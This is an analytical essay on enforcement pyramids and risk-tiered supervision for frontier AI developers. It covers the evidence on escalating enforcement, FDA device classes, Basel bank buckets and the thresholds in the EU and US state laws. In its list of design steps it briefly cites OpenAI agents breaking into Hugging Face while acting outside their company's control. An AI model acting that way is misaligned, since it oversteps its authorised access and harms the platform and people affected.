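# Enforcement pyramids and risk-tiered supervision for frontier AI

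## What an enforcement pyramid is and what it would regulate in AI

An enforcement pyramid is a set of responses, ordered by severity, that a regulator can make when a firm breaks the rules. Advice and persuasion are at the bottom, closing the business is at the top, and the regulator escalates only as far as the firm's conduct requires. The levels narrow toward the top because the regulator uses the more severe responses less often.

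The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued for such a ladder in a 1985 book on coal-mine safety. It became widely known through the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and Braithwaite. The book also gave its name to the wider theory that a regulator should escalate or relent according to how the firm behaves.

Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home has too few staff on the night shift, records the problem and tells the manager to fix it. (Bank examiners would call this a supervisory finding, meaning a recorded problem that the firm must fix, short of a formal sanction.) If nothing has changed by the next visit, the regulator sends a warning letter. After that comes a fine, then a criminal prosecution, then suspension of the home's licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the home hires the staff at any point, the regulator moves back down the pyramid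 and treats it as a cooperative firm again. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives roughly this sequence. The theory is about the pyramid's shape, and Braithwaite notes that the particular rungs will differ between industries.

### Why a severe top rung keeps most cases at the bottom

The argument starts from the mixed motives of firms. Some comply only when compliance pays. Most comply most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may lean either way from one month to the next. Persuasion alone will fail with firms motivated by money, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of the others, who will start looking for loopholes. It will also run through its budget, because litigation costs more than persuasion. Braithwaite remarks that a highly punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. On this account,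 regulators have to rely more on persuasion in industries where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the detailed rules, and AI fits that description.

The political scientist John Scholz reached much the same advice from game theory, treating regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, the firm gains by cheating a lenient regulator, and the regulator gains by being harsh with a cooperative firm. If both do this, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the two sides meet repeatedly, a strategy called tit for tat does well in many circumstances. A player using it cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

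Tit for tat needs only two settings, but regulators need a whole ladder of sanctions to make their threats credible. If a broadcasting regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the sanction is so drastic that the regulator could use it only for the most extraordinary offences. Every station knows this, so the threat is not credible for ordinary breaches. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a ladder with a large gap above the warning level a "broken pyramid", and suspects that it may be even worse than having no formal sanctions at all.

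A pyramid can also fail because its harshest sanction is too mild. A rich firm can treat a modest fine as a cost of business and pay it every year, unless it expects something worse to follow. Each sanction deters partly because a harsher one can follow it, which is why Braithwaite thinks a taller pyramid leads to more cases being resolved at the base. Besides deterring violations, revoking licences at the top removes firms that will not or cannot comply, whatever the incentives.

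Some evidence supported this. In the 1980s Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and found a cluster that they named "Benign Big Guns". These agencies could take over banks, revoke broadcasting licences or halt production on oil rigs, but never or hardly ever did so. Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether these agencies got better results than the rest, and whether escalation improves compliance is an empirical question. A powerful agency may also leave its powers unused because of regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Because of this danger, Braithwaite insists on including third parties, such as unions or public interest groups, in what would otherwise be a private deal between state and business.

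### Hazard and conduct are different scales

Many regulators that use a ladder also practise risk-based supervision, giving more inspection and stricter duties to firms or products that could do more harm, regardless of past conduct. They sort firms or products into tiers, and everyone in a tier has the same duties and receives the same level of supervision. For example, a chemical plant gets more visits than a bakery, even if the plant's managers have always followed the rules.

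Supervision tiers rise with the hazard, while a business moves up the enforcement pyramid because of its misconduct. In the OECD's toolkit for inspectorates, one principle ties the frequency of inspection to the level of risk, and a separate one ties the enforcement response to the profile and behaviour of the particular business.

In practice they are easy to confuse. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, describe how regulators score firms. Regulators assess the inherent risk of what a firm does and its management and controls, including its compliance record, then combine the two assessments or offset one against the other. This is a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors, since the chance of harm depends on both, but it is a poor guide to what the regulator should do when they arrive.

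Suppose an AI regulator scores each developer from 1 to 5 on hazard and from 1 to 5 on misconduct, and adds them up. One developer has a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, but it tests thoroughly and reports every incident the same day. It scores 5 + 1 = 6. Another has a mild model that could do little damage in anyone's hands, and it files its reports late and fudges its test results. It scores 1 + 5 = 6. Identical scores, and almost nothing about their treatment should be the same:

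| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous model** | Top tier, bottom rung. Frequent testing and inspection; the two sides settle problems by discussion. | Top tier, high rung. The same close inspection, plus penalties, and an order to stop if the danger is immediate. |
| **Mild model** | Low tier, bottom rung. Occasional checks and advice. | Low tier, rising rungs. A warning and then a fine for the false report, but no standing team of inspectors. |

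If the regulator fines the careful developer because its model is dangerous, it punishes a breach that never happened, and the developer learns that being careful doesn't protect it from fines. If the regulator relaxes its inspections because the developer has behaved well, it relies heavily on that good behaviour continuing. It would be an easy mistake to overlook the careless developer's false report because its model is harmless, but the same people may be training a dangerous one next year.

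The scales meet when risks are potentially catastrophic. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that escalating step by step may be the wrong approach to such risks, and that the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Tit for tat depends on there being another round in which to retaliate, and after a large enough disaster there might not be one. So a regime for dangerous technology usually also needs an emergency order, separate from the pyramid. This is a time-limited legal order to stop or restrict a product (here, an AI model) before an investigation is complete, and it need not imply that the firm did anything wrong.

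### What there is to regulate

The regulated firms would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers are concerned about severe harms, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the AI.

Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European Union's is 10^25. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it appeals to regulators because few companies can afford so much of it. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators target such bottlenecks, and large, well-resourced companies, to keep the rules narrow and the burden low.

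A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards, such as the ability to walk a novice through making a biological weapon. The events of spring 2026 show why governments care about ability as well as size. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model that April, and the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable systems before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, treats this as the point where a deregulatory administration reached the limits of deregulation.

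Developers generally write their capability thresholds into a safety framework, a published document that describes how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments, and found that all call for developers to write such a document, publish it at least in redacted form, and assess and reduce the risks.

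Besides the pyramid for single firms, Braithwaite proposed a second one for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation, moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which the state holds firms to rules they had a large part in writing, and ends in direct command with automatic punishment. Regulation of frontier AI began with voluntary promises, and laws that require a company to publish its own safety framework have moved it up about one step.

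The weak point is that the company is also the main source of evidence about whether it follows its framework. One remedy is an independent verifier, an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims. Some proposals would have the government license these verifiers. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether to require outside evaluation. Illinois does, but California and New York dropped the requirement before their bills became law.

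### Who can supervise frontier AI in December 2026

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most complete set of powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

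The Office also uses them in roughly the order Braithwaite would advise. The European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, and describes the preceding year as very cooperative. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter to the European Council in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to see the rules fully enforced. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with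 its stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

In the United States, the frontier AI statutes are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one built around published safety frameworks. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has plenty of influence over AI companies but, so far, few statutory powers designed to regulate them. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with five companies to examine their models before release, and an executive order in June 2026 kept the scheme voluntary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee was still working that month on a bill to write the centre into law. Yet on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing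 two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. This looks a lot like Scott's broken pyramid, with cooperative testing at the bottom, a drastic measure borrowed from trade law near the top, and very little statute in between.

That may change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none yet law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

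### The steps in designing a regime

Someone drafting one of these laws, or judging it, has a series of decisions to work through, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Find out whether escalating enforcement has improved compliance in other industries.
2. Sort developers and models into tiers.
3. Choose the capability thresholds that trigger closer oversight.
4. Decide how closely to inspect each tier.
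5. Build the ladder of sanctions, without large gaps.
6. Set the rules for moving a developer up the ladder, and back down.
7. Provide an emergency power to stop a model.
8. Keep the supervisors and auditors independent of the companies they check.
9. Try the design on a real case, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents acting outside the company's control.

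## Whether escalating enforcement improves compliance

Regulators around the world have adopted enforcement pyramids, but researchers have not shown that a pyramid produces more compliance, on average, than the methods it replaced. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the looser claim that regulators do well to combine several kinds of intervention. How useful this evidence is to someone drafting an AI law depends on what the tests measured and how closely a few AI developers resemble the taxpayers, factories and brokers studied.

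### What the tests found

In *Responsive regulation in practice*, Jeroen van der Heijden (2020) started with 1,012 journal articles and found only 30 that had directly observed how responsive regulation performed. These articles covered 24 cases, 19 of which involved some form of tit for tat. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, either the result depended heavily on how officials applied the approach and how firms experienced it, or the researchers saw no difference.

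Eight successes against six is about what chance would produce, and four of the eight did not have the improvement quantified. One of the clearer successes also reversed the pyramid's order. In China's Jiangsu province, local officials enforcing a new energy-efficiency rule began formally and coercively, then relaxed once they had learned which firms were willing to comply. This case supports adjusting enforcement to firms' behaviour, but it gives little support for starting with the mildest measures.

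Taxation is the only field where van der Heijden considers the evidence strong, and even there he cautions that modest efforts by a tax authority tend to bring in a lot of money anyway. It is also an odd field to generalise from to AI, because a tax authority deals with millions of people and can measure its results in dollars, while an AI regulator would deal with perhaps ten companies and have no comparable measure.

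In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) set out to test the theory on business regulation in Australia. They measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions during an investigation. Their data probably come from a survey of 999 of the country's largest businesses, which Parker and Nielsen also used to study compliance with competition and consumer law in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*.

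Nielsen and Parker tested two readings of "responsive". One is tit for tat, and the other borrows from restorative justice, where the parties talk through the harm and agree how to repair it. They found little sign that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, and none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that restorative treatment was associated with better attitudes, but it was not associated with better behaviour.

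An AI regulator would want to improve both developers' behaviour and their attitudes to compliance. Compliant behaviour prevents the harm, but the regulator cannot see most of what happens inside a developer and has to rely on attitudes there.

The main evidence for mixing interventions is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It sorted the interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single interventions, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not consistently. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

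Braithwaite lists this finding first among recent evidence that Ayres and Braithwaite's theory works, but it supports about half of the theory. A regulator can combine inspections, advice and fines without using them in ascending order, and the finding doesn't show whether the order matters. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, more or less accepts this. He finds the conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data, and leaves the question of how to combine punishment and persuasion to further research.

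Those limits are serious. Two years later, the same four researchers returned to their data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) and argued that pooling studies is problematic in a field whose central concept is so unclear. Price-fixing and river pollution are both "corporate crime", but there is no obvious reason why the same remedy should work on both. The evaluation body 3ie gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "low".

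Randomised experiments are rare in this field, because regulators are reluctant to treat similar firms differently. The Dutch financial markets authority agreed to one. Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018), in *The Tone from Above*, registered their hypotheses in advance and then varied the letters in which the authority tells financial intermediaries to fill in a compulsory self-assessment. Some firms got a strict letter with bare directions to the relevant information. Others got a warm one, with offers of help and an emphasis on shared goals. (A printing error put about 30 of the letters on Heineken's paper, though leaving those firms out changed little.)

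Van Duin and colleagues expected the warm letter to bring in fuller and more precise answers, but across 4,577 firms it made no difference on average. Among firms without a long-term outlook, it slightly lowered the quality of the reports, a borderline statistically significant result (p = 0.052). Firms with a long-term outlook reported about equally well with either letter. The researchers think it plausible that some firms read the friendly tone as a sign of weak enforcement.

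The experiment varied only the tone used at the pyramid's lowest level and included no escalation, so it provides little evidence about pyramids as a whole. But frontier AI laws also rely heavily on companies' self-reports, and a regulator that starts with a warm tone should probably make clear from the start that it checks them.

Escalating enforcement can also do harm. Among the studies in van der Heijden's review, May and Winter found that a formal approach can backfire beyond a certain threshold. Mascini and van Wijk describe a vicious circle in which harsh enforcement makes sceptical firms more sceptical, and they found that firms tend to see inspectors as harsher than the inspectors intend to be.

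*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019), a theoretical article, tries to explain when escalation will go well. Its main hypothesis is that tit for tat works best where the law matches what people already think is right. People need to support the content of the rule, accept the lawmaker's authority, and agree with the law about who is to blame. If Gezelius is right, an AI developer's staff might well accept a penalty for hiding a dangerous test result, but a fine over a form they consider pointless could lose the regulator goodwill it will need later.

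### Why the evidence is hard to read

Regulators escalate against the worst offenders, and this alone can make an effective policy look harmful. Suppose an agency oversees 100 firms, of which 90 commit two violations a year each and ten commit 20. The agency escalates against those ten, which cuts their violations by half. A researcher who then compares the two groups will find ten violations a year at each firm that faced escalation and two at each of the others, and could wrongly conclude that escalation increases violations.

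Comparing the ten firms with their own past risks the opposite error, overstating the effect of enforcement, because a firm caught in an unusually bad year will often improve the next year anyway. Assigning sanctions at random would solve both problems, but no regulator will revoke licences that way.

It is also unclear how many regulators have tried the theory as written. The Australian Taxation Office adopted a pyramid in the late 1990s with academic help, and even there practice departed from the theory. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, recounts Vivienne Waller's study of tax officers' visits to used-car dealers, officially to check registration details and start a cooperative relationship. The officers were unsure whether to notice suspicious behaviour or ignore it. The dealers didn't believe the official reason, since the government already had their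 details. The tax office then sometimes acted on suspicions that the visits had raised. If the dealers' compliance had worsened, it would have been hard to tell whether the pyramid had failed or the dealers had felt tricked.

In other cases, van der Heijden cannot tell whether a regulator deliberately followed the theory or a researcher later interpreted the regulator's work to fit it. Many of the studies also examined schemes less than five years old.

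Another problem is who supplies the data. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen defend anonymous surveys of business people as a way to step outside the political debate about a regulator. That defence is reasonable for measuring opinions but weaker for counting violations, which a firm may not know about or may not admit.

Baldwin and Black describe extensive under-reporting in Britain's sea fishing quota system, which relied on skippers to report their own catches. Government auditors judged the number of undetected infringements impossible to determine, so the responsible department could not tell whether a change of strategy had helped.

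Braithwaite's remedy, in his essay on the meta-analysis, is to measure the outcomes a law is meant to improve. He argues that policymakers care more about workplace deaths and injuries than about compliance with safety rules, so researchers should count deaths and injuries. This works where accidents are frequent enough to show a trend. The AI disasters that most worry lawmakers have not happened, so an AI regulator would have to rely on smaller incidents and near misses, many of which it would learn about from the developers.

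### Two criticisms and Braithwaite's replies

The pyramid spread even though regulators found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Mascini (2013) argues in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that practitioners liked it partly because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they wanted. Scholars, in Mascini's account, liked having a practical way to improve regulation that fitted the fashion for depoliticising the regulation of capitalist economies. According to Mascini, this popularity led people to reduce Ayres and Braithwaite's book to its diagram and neglect the normative questions at its centre.

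This criticism applies to AI with some force. A pyramid helps to enforce a standard, whatever the standard is. If a developer writes its own safety framework and commits to very little in it, even flawless enforcement won't achieve much. Somebody still has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and escalating sanctions don't help with that decision.

Braithwaite (2013), in *Relational republican regulation*, replied to his critics in the same issue of the journal. He accepts a number of their points and argues that responsive regulation is fundamentally about making regulation more relational when it matters. He also reasserts the political values behind the theory. Practitioners who reject those values can still learn from it, but he thinks regulation tends toward tyranny unless it is explicitly committed to reducing domination, meaning the power of some people over others. His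 reply to Mascini is closer to agreement than to rebuttal, and it doesn't say where to set the standard.

Baldwin and Black object to the pyramid on practical grounds. In 2005 they studied enforcement in seven areas of the UK's environment and agriculture department, using fifty interviews, and found little resemblance to a two-player game between regulator and firm. Competition or the culture of an industry often influences a firm's behaviour more than the regulator does. Agencies may lack the money to escalate, or fear the political consequences. De-escalating is also hard, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on.

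Several agencies may also be responsible for the same problem, and then the firm receives what Baldwin and Black call regulatory "white noise". After a single incident, a frontier developer could easily hear from the EU AI Office, three American states and several parts of the federal government. If one is persuading while another is punishing, the developer can't tell how its cooperation has affected its treatment.

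Under their alternative, "really responsive regulation", the regulator responds to how well the firm complies and also to the firm's outlook and ways of working, the institutions around the regulator, the different logics of the regulator's tools, the regime's results, and changes in any of these. It should do so at every stage, from detecting breaches to revising the whole strategy.

Braithwaite had already moved some way in this direction. Baldwin and Black report that in his later work the regulator still starts with negotiation, but then keeps negotiating only with "virtuous" firms, deters "rational" ones, and puts incompetent or irrational ones out of action, for example by revoking their licences. Baldwin and Black regard this as a fundamental break with the game theory behind tit for tat. The notice for a later Braithwaite talk, UBC's *Fasken Visiting Scholar Lecture* (2010), likewise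 describes regulation that responds to industry context and the environment as well as to firms' moves.

So the two sides largely agree on principle. The expanded version is expensive because the regulator has to study every firm's outlook, although this matters less with ten developers than with ten thousand fishing boats. A regulator that responds to everything is also hard to predict, and a threat of escalation works only if the firm can anticipate it.

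### How well frontier AI meets the theory's conditions

Responsive regulation is most likely to improve compliance when the regulator and the firm interact repeatedly, the regulator can see what the firm does, mistakes are reversible, and the firm believes the regulator would use its most severe sanction. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Frontier AI allows for repeated dealings between regulator and firm, at least in principle. There are few developers, they release new models often, and a regulator could have staff who know each company well. But Van der Heijden expects responsive regulation to work better when firms also have a long time horizon, and the Dutch experiment suggests the same. A developer that thinks the next model will decide who wins the market may care very little about its standing with the regulator in three years' time, even if it is large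 and well established.

Visibility is worse, because outsiders can test a released model but can't easily see which dangerous results a developer left out of its report, or how its staff use a stronger model internally. The industry is somewhat like fishing, where crews report their own catch. The small number of companies again helps. The Dutch authority supervises about 7,000 intermediaries and communicates with most of them by letter, while an AI regulator could afford to send people to every frontier developer.

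Starting with mild enforcement is less risky when a breach can be reversed. A late incident report, a vague safety framework or a skipped test is usually fixable, so the regulator loses little by starting with a conversation. A developer can also withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, or a thief has copied them. When the harm can't be undone, a regulator that starts with a warning letter may get no second chance to prevent it.

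The most severe sanction in the pyramid is withdrawing a model from the market. As more businesses and public services come to depend on the leading AI models, that threat may become as hard to believe as a threat to take a television station off the air. The European Commission has the legal power to withdraw a model, but developers may doubt that it would cut off a system that half of Europe's companies used.

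Very rich developers can also pay fines that would ruin an ordinary firm, and their home governments may value them enough to protect them politically. But the US export controls on two Anthropic models in June should have made the threat of drastic action more credible.

The conditions for escalation to improve compliance hold reasonably well for routine breaches by companies that the regulator sees every month, but poorly for a single irreversible act by a developer racing its competitors.

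### Approval, fixed penalties and liability

A legislature could instead require approval before release, which would help most with the enforcement pyramid's greatest weaknesses. A developer would have to show that a model is safe enough before anyone outside the company could use it, as the MONITOR Act would require for advanced models. The developer, which has the evidence, would have to produce it. Competition would also do less damage, because a developer that delays a release to finish its tests needn't fear that a less careful rival will launch an untested model.

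Refusing to approve a model before launch is also a more credible sanction than withdrawing it afterwards, because withdrawal disrupts every customer who has built something on the model as well as its developer. Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair, critics of the original pyramid whose work Baldwin and Black discuss, make a similar point. They suggest looking beyond escalating punishment to other measures, including more screening in advance.

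The main difficulty with an approval regime is defining "safe enough" for a technology that researchers don't know how to measure well. If the standard is vague, approval may become a negotiation with the developer, and the regulator would again be relying on persuasion, but with more work to do. Approval at release also misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company trains a model or uses it internally. The regulator would still need a way to respond to a developer that misleads the examiners, so approval is better seen as an addition to the pyramid for the most dangerous models than as a replacement.

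Fixed penalties are arguably the fairest approach. Karen Yeung, another critic whom Baldwin and Black discuss, objects that under responsive regulation the sanction depends on the firm's cooperation rather than the seriousness of the breach. A company that causes widespread harm can receive a light penalty if it cooperates afterwards, while one that disputes a minor breach is punished harshly. With a fixed schedule, everyone knows the penalties in advance and similar cases are treated alike. It also takes the decision away from officials who might be reluctant to confront a powerful company. American banking law similarly sets out what the supervisor should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels.

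Valerie Braithwaite advocates responsive regulation but accepts that fixed rules work well for processing large numbers of routine tax returns. She objects to using them on ambiguous cases, where officials may make consistent but ill-informed decisions. Much of frontier AI safety is ambiguous in this way, and nobody can list next year's violations in advance. But some duties are simple, such as reporting an incident by a deadline, and a fixed penalty for lateness would avoid disputes.

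It is less certain that such penalties would deter. A year after Australia introduced criminal sanctions for cartels, researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed the public, including 567 business people whose work might bring them into contact with cartel conduct. Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?* reports that the research exposed problems with the reform's assumptions about both fear of punishment and moral persuasion. Braithwaite (2018) concedes that the evidence that deterrence reduces crime is generally thin, and would keep deterrence as one layer among several. This is a problem for both fixed penalties and the pyramid, which relies on firms' fear of the harshest sanctions to keep them cooperating at the lower levels.

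The case for relying on liability alone is that the developer knows far more about its model than any regulator will. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, including ones not in any rulebook. Victims and their lawyers investigate harms at their own expense. Courts are also harder to capture than a small agency that deals with the same ten companies all year.

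Escalating enforcement works best for harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a one in a thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If the release would bring in $5 billion of profit, liability alone would not deter the company.

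## Sorting developers and models into tiers

Lawmakers have to decide which AI companies and models need close supervision before anyone knows how they will behave. They usually do this with thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts everyone above it under more scrutiny. They point out that scrutiny increases abruptly at a threshold even though most risks rise gradually, and that lawmakers have to pick something measurable even when they can't fully measure the danger.

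Regulators of medical devices and banks have done this kind of sorting for years, and their mistakes are well documented.

### Medical devices: three classes and a cheaper route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually need no formal testing. Most devices in class II, which includes powered wheelchairs, need only 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests alone. Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. These examples come from Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*.

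HealthLeaders gives estimates of $18,200 for the FDA to review a 510(k) submission and $870,000 for a premarket approval, almost 50 times as much. An agency short of money has a strong reason to use the cheaper route, and for years the FDA used it even for some devices in class III, the top class. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that congressional auditors found the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through the 510(k) process between 2003 and 2007. The auditors concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require premarket approval for them.

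The best-known evidence that this did harm is *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), which examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the fault could cause serious health problems or death. The device had come through the 510(k) process in 80 of these recalls (71%) and through premarket approval in 21.

The 71% figure is less damning than it sounds. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, and 99% of them had used the 510(k) route. If both routes produced equally risky devices, about 99% of recalls would involve 510(k) devices. They found that manufacturers had issued a recall of the most serious kind for 5.2% of the devices with premarket approval and 0.8% of the 510(k) devices. After adjusting for time on the market, the hazard of such a recall was 7.3 times as high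 for the devices with premarket approval.

So the higher classes do seem to contain the more dangerous devices, although regulators also watch class III devices more closely after approval and may find more of their faults as a result. Neither study shows how many recalls a clinical trial would have prevented. The same recall data contain better evidence of misclassification, since 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in class III. The FDA had recognised that these devices were high-risk but still let them through the less demanding 510(k) route.

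An AI regulator could easily repeat the statistical mistake. If lightly supervised models cause most of the incidents in 2028, that may only mean there are many of them. The regulator would need to compare the rate of incidents in each tier, preferably adjusted for how widely people use the models.

Devices also change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, a study of 373 class III devices, counted 10,766 later modifications that the FDA approved as supplements, or about 29 per device. Devices with more supplements were more likely to face a recall. One such modification led to the recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead, which the FDA's database lists under the original device's approval. AI developers often modify their models, so a tier that fits a model at release may not fit it six months later.

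### Banks: a score from many indicators

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses a formula to sort the world's largest banks into tiers called buckets. It scores each bank on 13 indicators in five equally weighted groups: size, links with other financial firms, cross-border business, complexity, and how hard it would be for other firms to take over the bank's services. The score determines the bank's bucket, and each bucket has its own capital surcharge, which is extra shareholders' money that the bank must have available to absorb losses. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets in the lowest bucket and rises in steps to 3.5% in the highest.

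A composite score like this is harder to game than a single number. Suppose a bank moves a fifth of its assets elsewhere shortly before the measurement date. If regulators looked only at size, its score would fall by 20%. Under the Basel formula, a bank that scores equally in every category would lower its score by only 4%. To lower it further, the bank would have to cut its derivatives, payments or foreign lending, which would mean giving up real business and would probably make it less dangerous.

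Even so, banks manage their scores. Economists at the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank have found that large banks reduce some activities, notably derivatives, toward the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and then expand them again. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

AI lawmakers might also want to copy the Basel method's use of relative scores. Each indicator measures a bank's share of a total for all the large banks, so a bank's score doesn't rise just because the whole industry has grown. A fixed compute threshold doesn't adjust for industry growth. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regime designed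 for the frontier would by then cover many fairly ordinary models.

### Where the AI laws draw their lines

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then evaluate and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria it may consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its test results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that don't meet the numerical criteria.

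The American state laws first apply a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, then a test of company size. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The revenue threshold was originally $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

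An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as models "distilled" from them. Distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a switch to California's revenue test, according to the National Law Review, and signed the amended act in March 2026. The new definition no longer mentions distillation (New York State Senate, 2026). This omission is a loss because a distilled model can inherit much of the larger model's ability for a small fraction of the compute.

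Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create three tiers. All developers with a model above 10^26 operations would have reporting duties similar to California's. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. "Very large" ones would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier. Whether a developer counts as large would depend on both its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers would find it harder to manipulate three years of figures than the single calendar year used in the state laws, which is much the same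 reason the Basel Committee wants averages.

| | Which models count | Which developers have extra duties | Who can move the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | No separate test of company size | The Commission |
| **California SB 53** | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state department |
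| **New York RAISE Act** | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | The legislature, with recommendations from a state office |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year | The legislature |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | Over 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending. Very large: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending | A Commerce Department official, but only upward |

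The last entry in the table describes a serious flaw. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. Yet the bill would require this official to consider advances in hardware and algorithms and set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes others.

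Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it brings more harmless models above it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. If developers could build a dangerous model with 4 × 10^25 operations in 2029, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. State legislatures couldn't easily help either, because the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

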